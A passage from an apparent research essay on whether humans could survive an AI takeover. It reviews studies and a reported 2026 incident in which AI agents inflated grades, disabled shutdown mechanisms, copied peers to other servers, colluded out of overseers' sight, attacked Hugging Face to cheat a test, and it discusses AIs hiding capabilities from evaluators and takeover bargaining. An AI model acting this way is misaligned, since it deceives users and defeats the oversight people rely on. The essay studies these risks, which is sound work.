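| A monitor that responds to signs of distress | 21% | 11% | Under 1% |

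Models took protective measures in 43 percent of trials when the user said they were merely curious, but in 3 percent when the user said they wanted to measure how often the subjects cheated. If a useful purpose reduces care this much, an AI's care for humans might not last once the AI has industrial plans for Earth.

Claude and Gemini treated AIs from their own model family better than others, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Averaged over all settings, these differences were up to 13 percentage points. A preference for one's own family could put humans at a disadvantage, since they belong to no model family, but none of the recipients in these trials were human. Cassel and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, stress that they measured only apparent concern. A model may help another AI for reasons unrelated to that AI's welfare.

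### Protecting someone against the user's wishes

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) gave models tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another AI's shutdown or deletion. A model had to grade the other AI's work or manage the server that stored it. Nobody told the models to protect the other AI, but all eight, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so in some trials. They inflated grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other AI to a different server. The highest rate of such behavior was 99 percent.

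*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, confirmed the direction of the effect in five models but not its size. Its results were within 10 percentage points of the original for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

The replication also replaced the AI under review with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI had, so the behaviour doesn't seem to come from loyalty to other AIs. This may be the nearest thing to evidence that current models will act on their own initiative to save a particular person from harm. However, losing a job is very different from dying, and the models protected the employee by deceiving another person, the user.

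Models gave more protection to colleagues with a good record of cooperation, but even uncooperative colleagues got some. The researchers summarised each record as a trust score, 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative colleague and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. Humans who had fought against a takeover might look like uncooperative colleagues to the AIs that won.

Among Qwen3.5 models ranging from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger models generally protected others less. This might mean that care weakens as models become more capable, as Soares would expect. But the replication suggests that larger models may have learned more from their safety training, in which case they might just be more obedient.

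### Negotiating with greedy and selfish agents

In the peer-preservation trials, one model decided alone, but *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that had to agree on a deal. Each agent had secret scores for the possible deals and a minimum score it needed to reach, and one agent had a veto. When the researchers made one agent greedy, it got a higher score, but the group reached agreement less often. An indifferent AI that held out for a better deal could likewise do well on average while making it more likely that humans died.

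Greed wasn't the default in these games, because the cooperative agents had instructions to seek a balanced deal and to treat agreement as very important to them. The games are therefore better evidence of how well models can play a cooperative role than of whether they would choose it.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), people competed by writing instructions for AI negotiators. Warmth was crucial to success, though dominant agents got more value from the deals they made. Warmth might be more useful than dominance to an AI that wanted to save humans, because in the earlier ten-AI examples humans survived whenever there was a deal, and a bad price only left the caring AI with less.

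Later work partly solves the problem that AI agents can't make binding deals. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gave self-interested agents a way to negotiate contracts and carry them out. The agents did poorly when their positions were asymmetric. This is a bad sign for a caring minority, whose position would be very asymmetric because it would have few resources and want something the others hardly valued. The agents were also given the contract system, whereas AIs after a takeover would have to build one that the strongest of them couldn't break.

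An agent can make cooperation harder without being hostile. *Even More Deception* (2026) used a game of hidden roles, in which a seer can check other players and a doctor can protect them. The researchers gave players benevolent, individualistic or malevolent goals and counted how often they shared information about their roles or actions. The results combine four model families.

| Player's goal | Seer's statements that shared such information | Doctor's statements that did |
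|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 53% | 44% |
| Individualistic | 37% | 34% |
| Malevolent | 45% | 42% |

Individualistic players shared even less information than malevolent ones, who could use what they shared to mislead the others. Indifferent AIs might similarly keep quiet about what they would lose by sparing humans, which would make it harder for a caring AI to make them a good offer.

Altruism can also harm the agents that practise it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared selfish and altruistic groups in a simulation where agents could starve. With smaller models, the selfish groups did better and the altruistic ones sometimes starved. These agents needed their resources to survive, so the result is most relevant to the early years after a takeover, when keeping humans alive could use up much of a caring AI's resources.

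### Changing the majority without paying it

A minority can sometimes change what a whole group does by refusing to change its own behaviour. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name for something. Over many meetings, one name can become standard. A minority that always uses a different name can overturn the standard if it is large enough. In theoretical models, the necessary size is 10 to 40 percent of the population, and in experiments with people it is about 25 percent. Estimates from studies of real social change range from 0.3 to 40 percent.

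A minority that cares about humans and has something to offer in exchange faces no such threshold, but these studies suggest it might conform to the majority before it could bargain.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) created populations of copies of the same model, each holding one of two opinions. A population that started evenly divided settled on one particular opinion, but when only 10 percent held that opinion at the start, the population settled on the other in nearly every run. This didn't happen with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same pair of opinions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) similarly found, with four models in groups of 24, that some groups agreed on a word their members had individually disfavoured at the start.

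If an AI's care for humans were only a tendency to take their side, the AI could lose that tendency by conforming to the group, even if nobody altered the AI or took away any of its resources. An AI with a fixed goal of its own would have much less reason to conform.

The influence of a committed minority may also end when the minority disappears. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had 12 copies of Llama 3.1 8B decide whether to pass a security alert on to a human. Some copies always gave the same answer, and the rest moved towards it. When the researchers removed or replaced the committed copies, the average answer returned to near its old level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. A caring minority that protected humans only by setting an example might therefore have to keep setting it for humans to survive.

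The agents in this experiment had a strong reason to conform, because their instructions rewarded them for matching their partners and they had nothing else to gain or lose. Indifferent AIs with plans for Earth would probably be harder to influence by example, and a caring AI would have to offer them something.

### Objections during an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test would be scored so they could cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought.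 Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. The attack went ahead anyway, and more than 90 percent of the 533 agents using the message board at that stage quickly joined. Another agent avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but continued with other parts of the attack.

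In one case, an objection did change another agent's plan. An agent thought of emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, and it asked the other agents to consent or veto. One vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

This veto worked because the agent that wanted to act had asked first and accepted the answer. The agents had developed a custom of announcing plans so that others could veto them, but nothing enforced it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead when it heard none. The agent that refused to join the attack could withhold only its own help, and hundreds of others were available to replace it. Similarly, a caring AI that refused to join a takeover would have little bargaining power unless the others needed it.

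A caring AI could also threaten to warn humans, but none of these agents did. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting what the others were doing. Some of these agents saw no easy way to reach a human, and others didn't think reporting was their job.

The investigators relied on AI to search most of the records, so they may have missed some objections. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, so their choices were not 700 independent judgements. One researcher said OpenAI had also trained the agents to work together in some circumstances. A population of different models might have produced more dissent.

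The agents also had little to bargain over, since most of them wanted to cheat on the same test. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. Even so, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free riding. Copies of a caring model might share the burden of protecting humans just as easily. But Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents may have made these sacrifices because they saw the whole group as themselves. If so, the sacrifices are weak evidence that they would give anything up for outsiders.

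In the same incident, one agent informally promised to take part in a test that would probably ruin its own chances, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have gone through with the test, although nothing bound it to do so.

Promises between these agents were also hard to rely on because any agent could post under another's name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in all. The signatures could prove that two messages came from the same sender, but they couldn't make the sender keep a promise. The agents also had no lasting resources to put up as collateral, because each one's computing budget ended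 with its run.

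## Whether humans could survive if no powerful AI cared

If every powerful AI were indifferent to humans, none of them would have a reason of its own to give anything up for human survival. To survive, humans would have to be useful to the AIs or able to hurt them, or someone outside the population would have to reward the AIs for leaving humans alive.

### What humans can withhold or destroy

In the bargaining model that Mohseni uses, an indifferent AI will accept a deal that keeps humans above the pre-AI baseline only if

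x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

As before, x_h is the share of all resources that restores the baseline, θ is the fraction of the AI's productivity that would remain without human help, and γ is the loss humans could impose on it if talks failed, as a fraction of the most it could achieve.

Suppose an AI produces 100 units with human help and 70 without. It does better by cooperating as long as it keeps more than 70, so it would leave humans up to 30 percent of all resources. If people could also destroy 10 units in a conflict, the AI's alternative to cooperating would be worth only 60, and it would leave them up to 40 percent. An AI a thousand times as capable would gain a thousand times as much from human help but would also produce a thousand times as much alone, so its capability doesn't change the share it would leave humans.

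Humans need a much smaller share of resources to survive than to reach the baseline, so they could bargain for their lives with much less leverage. But an AI that wants human labour has to leave people enough to keep working. The table assumes that humans need 10 percent of all resources to reach the baseline, 1 percent to remain a working society and a billionth to survive.

| Productivity the AI keeps without humans | Loss humans can inflict | Most the AI would leave them | Enough for the baseline? | Enough to survive? |
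|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | None | 5% | No | Yes |
| 95% | 10% | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| 99.5% | None | Nothing | No | No |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | No | Yes |
| 100% | None | Nothing | No | No |

In the fourth row, the AI loses half a percent of its output if it works without people's help. That loss is five million times the share people need to survive, but the AI would have to leave them 1 percent to get their help, so it does better alone.

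These figures are only the most an AI would accept. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would leave humans just enough to keep them working, or what they could keep without a deal, if that was more.

Competition between AIs could raise what humans get. Mohseni considers several indifferent AIs that want human help when only one of them can have it. If the winner can make 100 units with people and the losers make 95 without them, the AIs will bid up to 5 percent of all resources, however many of them take part. If people add nothing to what an AI can do, the AIs will bid nothing.

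Humans also compete with one another. If an AI needs something that several groups of people can supply equally well, those groups undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. Only people who jointly control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, keep their bargaining power. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite of this kind stays above the baseline until the AI is nearly independent, while everybody else falls below it much earlier unless the AI is highly aligned. The elite might bargain only for itself, which would still count as human survival.

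Once the AIs can do everything themselves, humans can only threaten to cause damage. At Ord's rate of loss, a five-year delay would lose the AIs a billionth of all resources, so people who could set them back by more than that might in principle have enough leverage to bargain for their lives. However, this leverage shrinks as the AIs grow, because losing one power station matters much less to an AI that has a million than to one that has two. Fearon's commitment problem also applies, since an AI could agree to spare humans and then break the agreement once they could no longer hurt it.

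Goldstein limits his model of war between humans and AIs to AIs roughly as powerful as humans for a similar reason. He thinks strategic models of conflict don't apply when one side is dramatically stronger, as when people step on anthills.

Humans might not notice that they were losing their leverage. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it is aligned. Suppose the AI values being allowed to continue at 100, and an evaluation has a 30 percent chance of catching it if it hides its abilities. Its 70 percent chance of continuing is then worth 70, so it gains by hiding if it loses less than 70 by doing so. Mohseni therefore suggests monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AIs need still comes from people, as well as what the AIs can do.

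### Rulers who want what their subjects produce

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, is more hopeful about indifferent AIs. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. The AI buys the zinc if a government can punish theft and punishing it costs people less than tolerating it. Thompson then removes that protection and asks what else might restrain the AI.

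One restraint is that people can move to the territory of a rival AI. An AI that takes everything this year will have fewer people to take from next year. Thompson compares three payoffs: S is what the AI gets in a year when it takes everything, T is what it gets each year if it takes a moderate amount, and s is what it gets in every year after it has driven people away. The AI takes only the moderate amount if

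δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is how much it values a unit of zinc next year compared with one now. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the AI holds back as long as it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

The same condition applies to a single AI that people can't escape. People who lose everything have little reason to keep producing, so a patient ruler taxes them instead of taking everything. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat benefits when his subjects prosper. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could backfire. He accepts that the relationship might amount to slavery, but he thinks a patient owner would still provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output enough.

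The case is harder if an AI has only one chance to take from people. Thompson suggests that people could produce just enough to live on, so that they had nothing worth stealing. The AI could then pay them in advance to dig more zinc, so they would already owe it the zinc they delivered. If ignoring people is worth 40 to the AI and the zinc is worth 50 on delivery, the AI will pay as long as the wait reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth.

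All of this depends on human output being worth more than the resources people use. Suppose the AI could clear the land and mine zinc with machines that produced 80 units a year. Then s would be 80 instead of 20, and δ would have to be at least 2, but it can't exceed 1. Patience would now reduce humans' chances of survival, because a patient AI would value all the extra zinc it could mine after they were gone.

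Moving to a rival wouldn't help either. An indifferent rival would admit people only if they produced more than it could make with the space and energy they used. One of the reasons Thompson gives why a rival might take less from them is that it is more benevolent, but then it would be an AI that cares.

Withholding production has the same weakness. Thompson assumes that the AI would leave people alone if they had little to steal, because taking it would waste effort. That assumption fails if the AI wants the land under their farms. A production strike also requires people to act together, and Mohseni's result suggests that rival suppliers would undercut one another.

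Thompson argues that human work would keep its value because of comparative advantage, Ricardo's argument, which Yudkowsky rejects. For example, one chip might mine as much zinc as ten people, or do design work worth a hundred times as much as that zinc. The AI would then gain most by using every chip for design and buying its zinc from miners. But if the land and energy that sustain ten miners could support one more chip, the AI would gain by getting rid of the miners. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who expects comparative advantage to preserve well-paid work for people, makes an exception for this case.

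Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a by-product. He suggests that humanity might bribe it to do less damage, and that people would try harder to find a way to bribe it if the damage was worse. But needing a bribe more doesn't mean that people have anything the AI wants.

His model is therefore most relevant to the early years, when AIs may still rely on human mines, factories and power stations. In the model, even indifferent AIs have a reason to keep many people alive during those years. This could matter a great deal if something else protected people later.

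### Property rights and the law

Legal rights might protect people who no longer produce anything useful. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that humans and AIs with conflicting goals would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best move is to disable the other first. Rights would let them trade, and many small trades over time could be worth more to both sides than a war.

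Mohseni points out that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. For other AIs, he objects that repeated trade protects people only while future trade is worth more to an AI than what it could seize. Goldstein also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic institutions, but this would protect people only while those institutions had some power over the AIs.

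The economist Robin Hanson made a more ambitious proposal in a 2009 blog post called "Prefer Law to Values". In Mohseni's summary, Hanson thinks that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could retire on income from what they own, without needing to be liked. Survival might require a billionth of all resources, and people who owned even 1 percent of an AI economy would have ten million times that.

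Mohseni's objection that any law needs an enforcer applies here too, but even indifferent AIs might have a selfish reason to enforce humans' property rights. They would probably want property law among themselves, and robbing humans could make other owners worry that they were next.

Suppose a breakdown of the legal order would cost an AI a tenth of its holdings, and taking the Earth would increase them by a billionth. The AI would then lose on average by taking the Earth if doing so raised the chance of a breakdown by more than 1 in 100 million. The argument is weaker if humans own more. If humans owned 1 percent of everything and the AIs could divide it in proportion to their own wealth, the AIs would gain by taking it unless that raised the chance of a breakdown by about 10 percentage points or more. The law might therefore protect people's lives better than their fortunes.

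However, the AIs could agree that only AIs have property rights. European powers fought one another repeatedly, yet in the 1880s they agreed on rules for dividing up Africa without consulting the people who lived there. AIs that could verify each other's intentions might be even better at excluding humans without putting their own property at risk. They might also think that human property rights made the legal order less safe, because people with money could build another superintelligence.

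### Siding with one group of AIs

Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. But the AIs would have to keep their plan secret until they were ready to act, and any one of them could expose it by warning humans. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent. If the twenty were copies of five models and every copy of a model made the same choice, the chance would fall to 23 percent.

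An AI might betray the others for a reward. Suppose the twenty AIs would share everything equally, but the takeover has only a 50 percent chance of success and a failed conspirator gets nothing. Each would then get 2.5 percent of all resources on average. An AI with an insatiable goal would want more than that to switch sides, and humans might not be willing to offer so much. An AI with modest goals could be much easier to win over. If a single galaxy would give it 90 percent of what it wanted, it would prefer a guaranteed galaxy to an even chance of a twentieth of the universe.

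Fear of betrayal could also break up the conspiracy. An AI that thought the others might inform on it would see less chance of success, and so would have more reason to inform on them first.

Humans have some advantages in making such an offer. They already have courts and generally uphold contracts, and only a few people or institutions would have to provide the reward. The conspirators would have to trust other AIs that were planning to break the law, although they might avoid relying on promises by ensuring that each kept some power after the takeover.

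The informer would also need to convince people. Evidence that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers might be easy to check, but people might be unable to judge a dispute between two superintelligences over whose design was safer. A misaligned AI could also accuse an honest one to get rid of a rival. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, none of the agents warned a human, although nobody had offered them a reward for it.

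Even a successful alliance could leave humans with an ally that didn't care about them. After helping to defeat the other nineteen AIs, that ally might be stronger than any remaining opponent. The alliance would protect people for longer if they used it to stop the takeover while they still controlled their ally. After a takeover, an AI at war with its rivals might want human help, but only while people had something useful to contribute.

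### Rewards from aliens

Greenblatt's estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* allow for indifferent AIs that spare humans in the hope of a reward from aliens they meet later. Any aliens who cared about humans might give an AI resources for having kept people alive, and they could check this fairly easily because the people would still be there.

The AI would have to wait a very long time for its reward. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because Earth would otherwise probably have been conquered already. Even if the AI and that civilisation set out now at nearly the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for about 50 million years. If the AI were noticeably impatient, the reward would be worthless to it.

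A patient AI could spare humans for a small chance of a later reward. If it thought there was a 1 percent chance of meeting aliens who would reward it for this, and sparing humans meant giving up a billionth of all resources, it would break even if it expected those aliens to give it just one part in 10 million of all resources when they met.

The reader who disagreed with Greenblatt's estimates doubted that many aliens would want to reward an AI for sparing humans. In the reader's view, the aliens would have to regret losing humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it, and general kindness wouldn't be enough. Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings care about things like human survival, but not obvious that the AI would respond to the prospect of a reward from them.

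### Rewards from humans in other worlds

The reward could also come from humans. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each possible outcome of an event happens in a separate branch of reality, so people might keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others. The branches can't communicate, but humans in one and an AI in another might each predict what the other would do and act on that prediction, which is called acausal trade. Humans who kept control could reward an AI that has the same goals as one that took over in another branch, on the condition that the one that took over would spare the people there.

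David Matolcsi proposes a more concrete version that uses simulations. He traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who suggested something similar on a message board in 2007. The proposal works as follows:

1. Humans in some worlds build an aligned superintelligence and go on to control a large part of the universe.
2. They use a little of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are so good that an AI that has only just taken over can't tell whether it is in one. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, people could use real planets with fake stars around them.
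3. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated society, the humans outside watch what it does. They want it to prevent other dangerous AIs but otherwise leave people alone. It must also rewrite itself so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. The AI must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is a simulation. If it cooperates, the humans give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.
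5. A misaligned AI that takes over in the real world can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations, so it spares humans too. When it later realises that its world is real, it has already bound itself.

Suppose an AI values every planet equally, and let p be the chance that it is in one of these simulations. If it spares humans, it gains ten planets with probability p and loses one planet, Earth, with probability 1 − p. Sparing them is better on average if 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must be greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent.

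A reward of ten planets would be far too small if sparing humans also slowed the AI down. Matolcsi thinks a year's delay could make the AI lose up to one part in 100 million of all resources, because aliens might claim some galaxies first. He would therefore raise the reward well above the AI's expected loss.

He would also reward partial success. An AI that killed some people during its takeover would get fewer than ten planets, but he would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some population alive and free. He asks for survival and freedom on Earth, not an ideal future, so the AI only has to predict fairly well what the simulators would reward, without understanding everything people value.

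An AI that mainly wanted to survive might accept even more demanding terms. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, give it a 50 percent chance if it merely left people alone, and give it at most a 25 percent chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. He doesn't want this offer to be a threat, so he would try to ensure that every AI in the simulations was better off for having existed.

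Matolcsi says the plan contains no clever trick, despite the title of his essay. Humans in luckier worlds would give up planets to save people in unluckier ones. Someone who wanted to maximize happiness across all the worlds might think this was a bad trade, because it would use up several planets to save one.

### Whether the survivors could afford it

Soares thinks the proposal is poor insurance. It resembles a pool in which civilisations agree to help one another if they lose control of AI, and the survivors use their resources to help the rest. A civilisation that was likely to succeed would gain little by sharing a pool with many that were likely to fail. Similarly, nobody would want to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already had a large tumour. The safer civilisation might do better to insure against closer dangers, such as a small group of its own citizens releasing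 an AI too early.

One answer is that the civilisations could agree as if they didn't yet know which of them would fail, just as people might accept someone who later smoked into an insurance pool if everyone joined at age ten. But Soares doubts that a competent civilisation would agree to ignore what it knew about its own competence.

How much the survivors must give up depends on how rare they are. Under the table's assumptions, each AI that takes over loses a billionth of its resources by sparing humans, and the survivors only have to make up for that loss.

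| Fraction of branches in which humans keep control | Fraction of their resources the survivors would have to spend |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | A billionth |
| 1 in 100 | About a ten-millionth |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | Everything |

Soares warns that a 20 percent chance of success doesn't mean that humans succeed in 20 percent of the branches from today. Someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed may give heads a 50 percent chance, but the coin shows the same side in every branch from then on. He suspects that the outcome for humanity is already settled in much the same way.

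In a comment that Matolcsi quotes, Soares imagines that victory would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. Humans would then succeed in about one branch in 4 × 10²². Given Ord's estimate of the number of stars within reach, the survivors could give at most about three stars for each branch that failed. That would more than make up for one planet, but not for the resources lost through even a short delay.

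Matolcsi sees no reason to count only the branches that start from the present. The survivors could come from histories that split off 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to have thought of the same plan. They could also simulate people who were less competent than themselves, so even if an AI concluded that the humans around it had never had a chance, that would not prove its world was real.

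Soares also objects that acausal trade would require the survivors to work out what the AIs in other branches wanted. One might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that this isn't a problem for the simulations, because the humans running them can see which AI has taken over and reward it with whatever it wants.

The survivors might also prefer to keep their planets. Greenblatt thinks nearly all potential benefactors could plausibly have better uses for their resources, but argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a tiny fraction of them could be enough. Suppose humans kept control in a tenth of all branches and divided everything equally, and one person in 10,000 put 1 percent of their share toward rescuing others. Their combined contribution would be more than 100 times what the AIs in the other branches would lose by sparing humans.

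Nobody today can force those future people to keep the promise. One commenter under Matolcsi's essay compared it to a child's promise to spend all his adult money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult would usually keep such a promise if it involved only one part in 100 million of his wealth. The commenter replied that the promise might seem a bigger sacrifice to people who could use every extra planet for something they valued.

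Misaligned AIs could run simulations too. Another commenter suggested that an AI which had already won could simulate younger versions of itself and let them do as they liked. If AIs won more often than humans, they would have more resources for this, and a young AI might conclude that any simulation it was in was probably run by another AI. The commenter thought that only how likely humans were to win and how much they would offer should matter, not the number of simulations. Matolcsi agrees that this is true for an ideal reasoner, but he wants to run many simulations in case the first AI to take over doesn't reason ideally.

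Matolcsi lists further ways the plan could fail. The AI might think of so many possible simulators with different wishes that it ignored them all. It might want something so terrible that no decent simulator would provide it. It might not take the argument seriously, although he suspects such an AI would struggle to take over the world. Even an AI that accepted the argument might kill billions of people during its takeover if this improved its chance of winning the whole universe.

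With several AIs in power, the plan would have to persuade every AI that could kill humans, or persuade one that could give the others resources in exchange for sparing them. In the ten-AI scenario, suppose all ten are indifferent to humans, but one thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is in a simulation that rewards it if humans survive. If it values the reward as much as 1,000 billionths of all resources, it would give up as much as 111 billionths to keep people alive. Sparing humans would cause the other nine to lose a total of only 1 billionth, so this AI could make the same kind of deal as a caring AI, and could be extorted in the same way.

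The AI would have to make the deal early. As it spread into space, it would find it less and less likely that anyone had simulated so large a world, and the amount it was willing to give up for the deal would fall towards zero.
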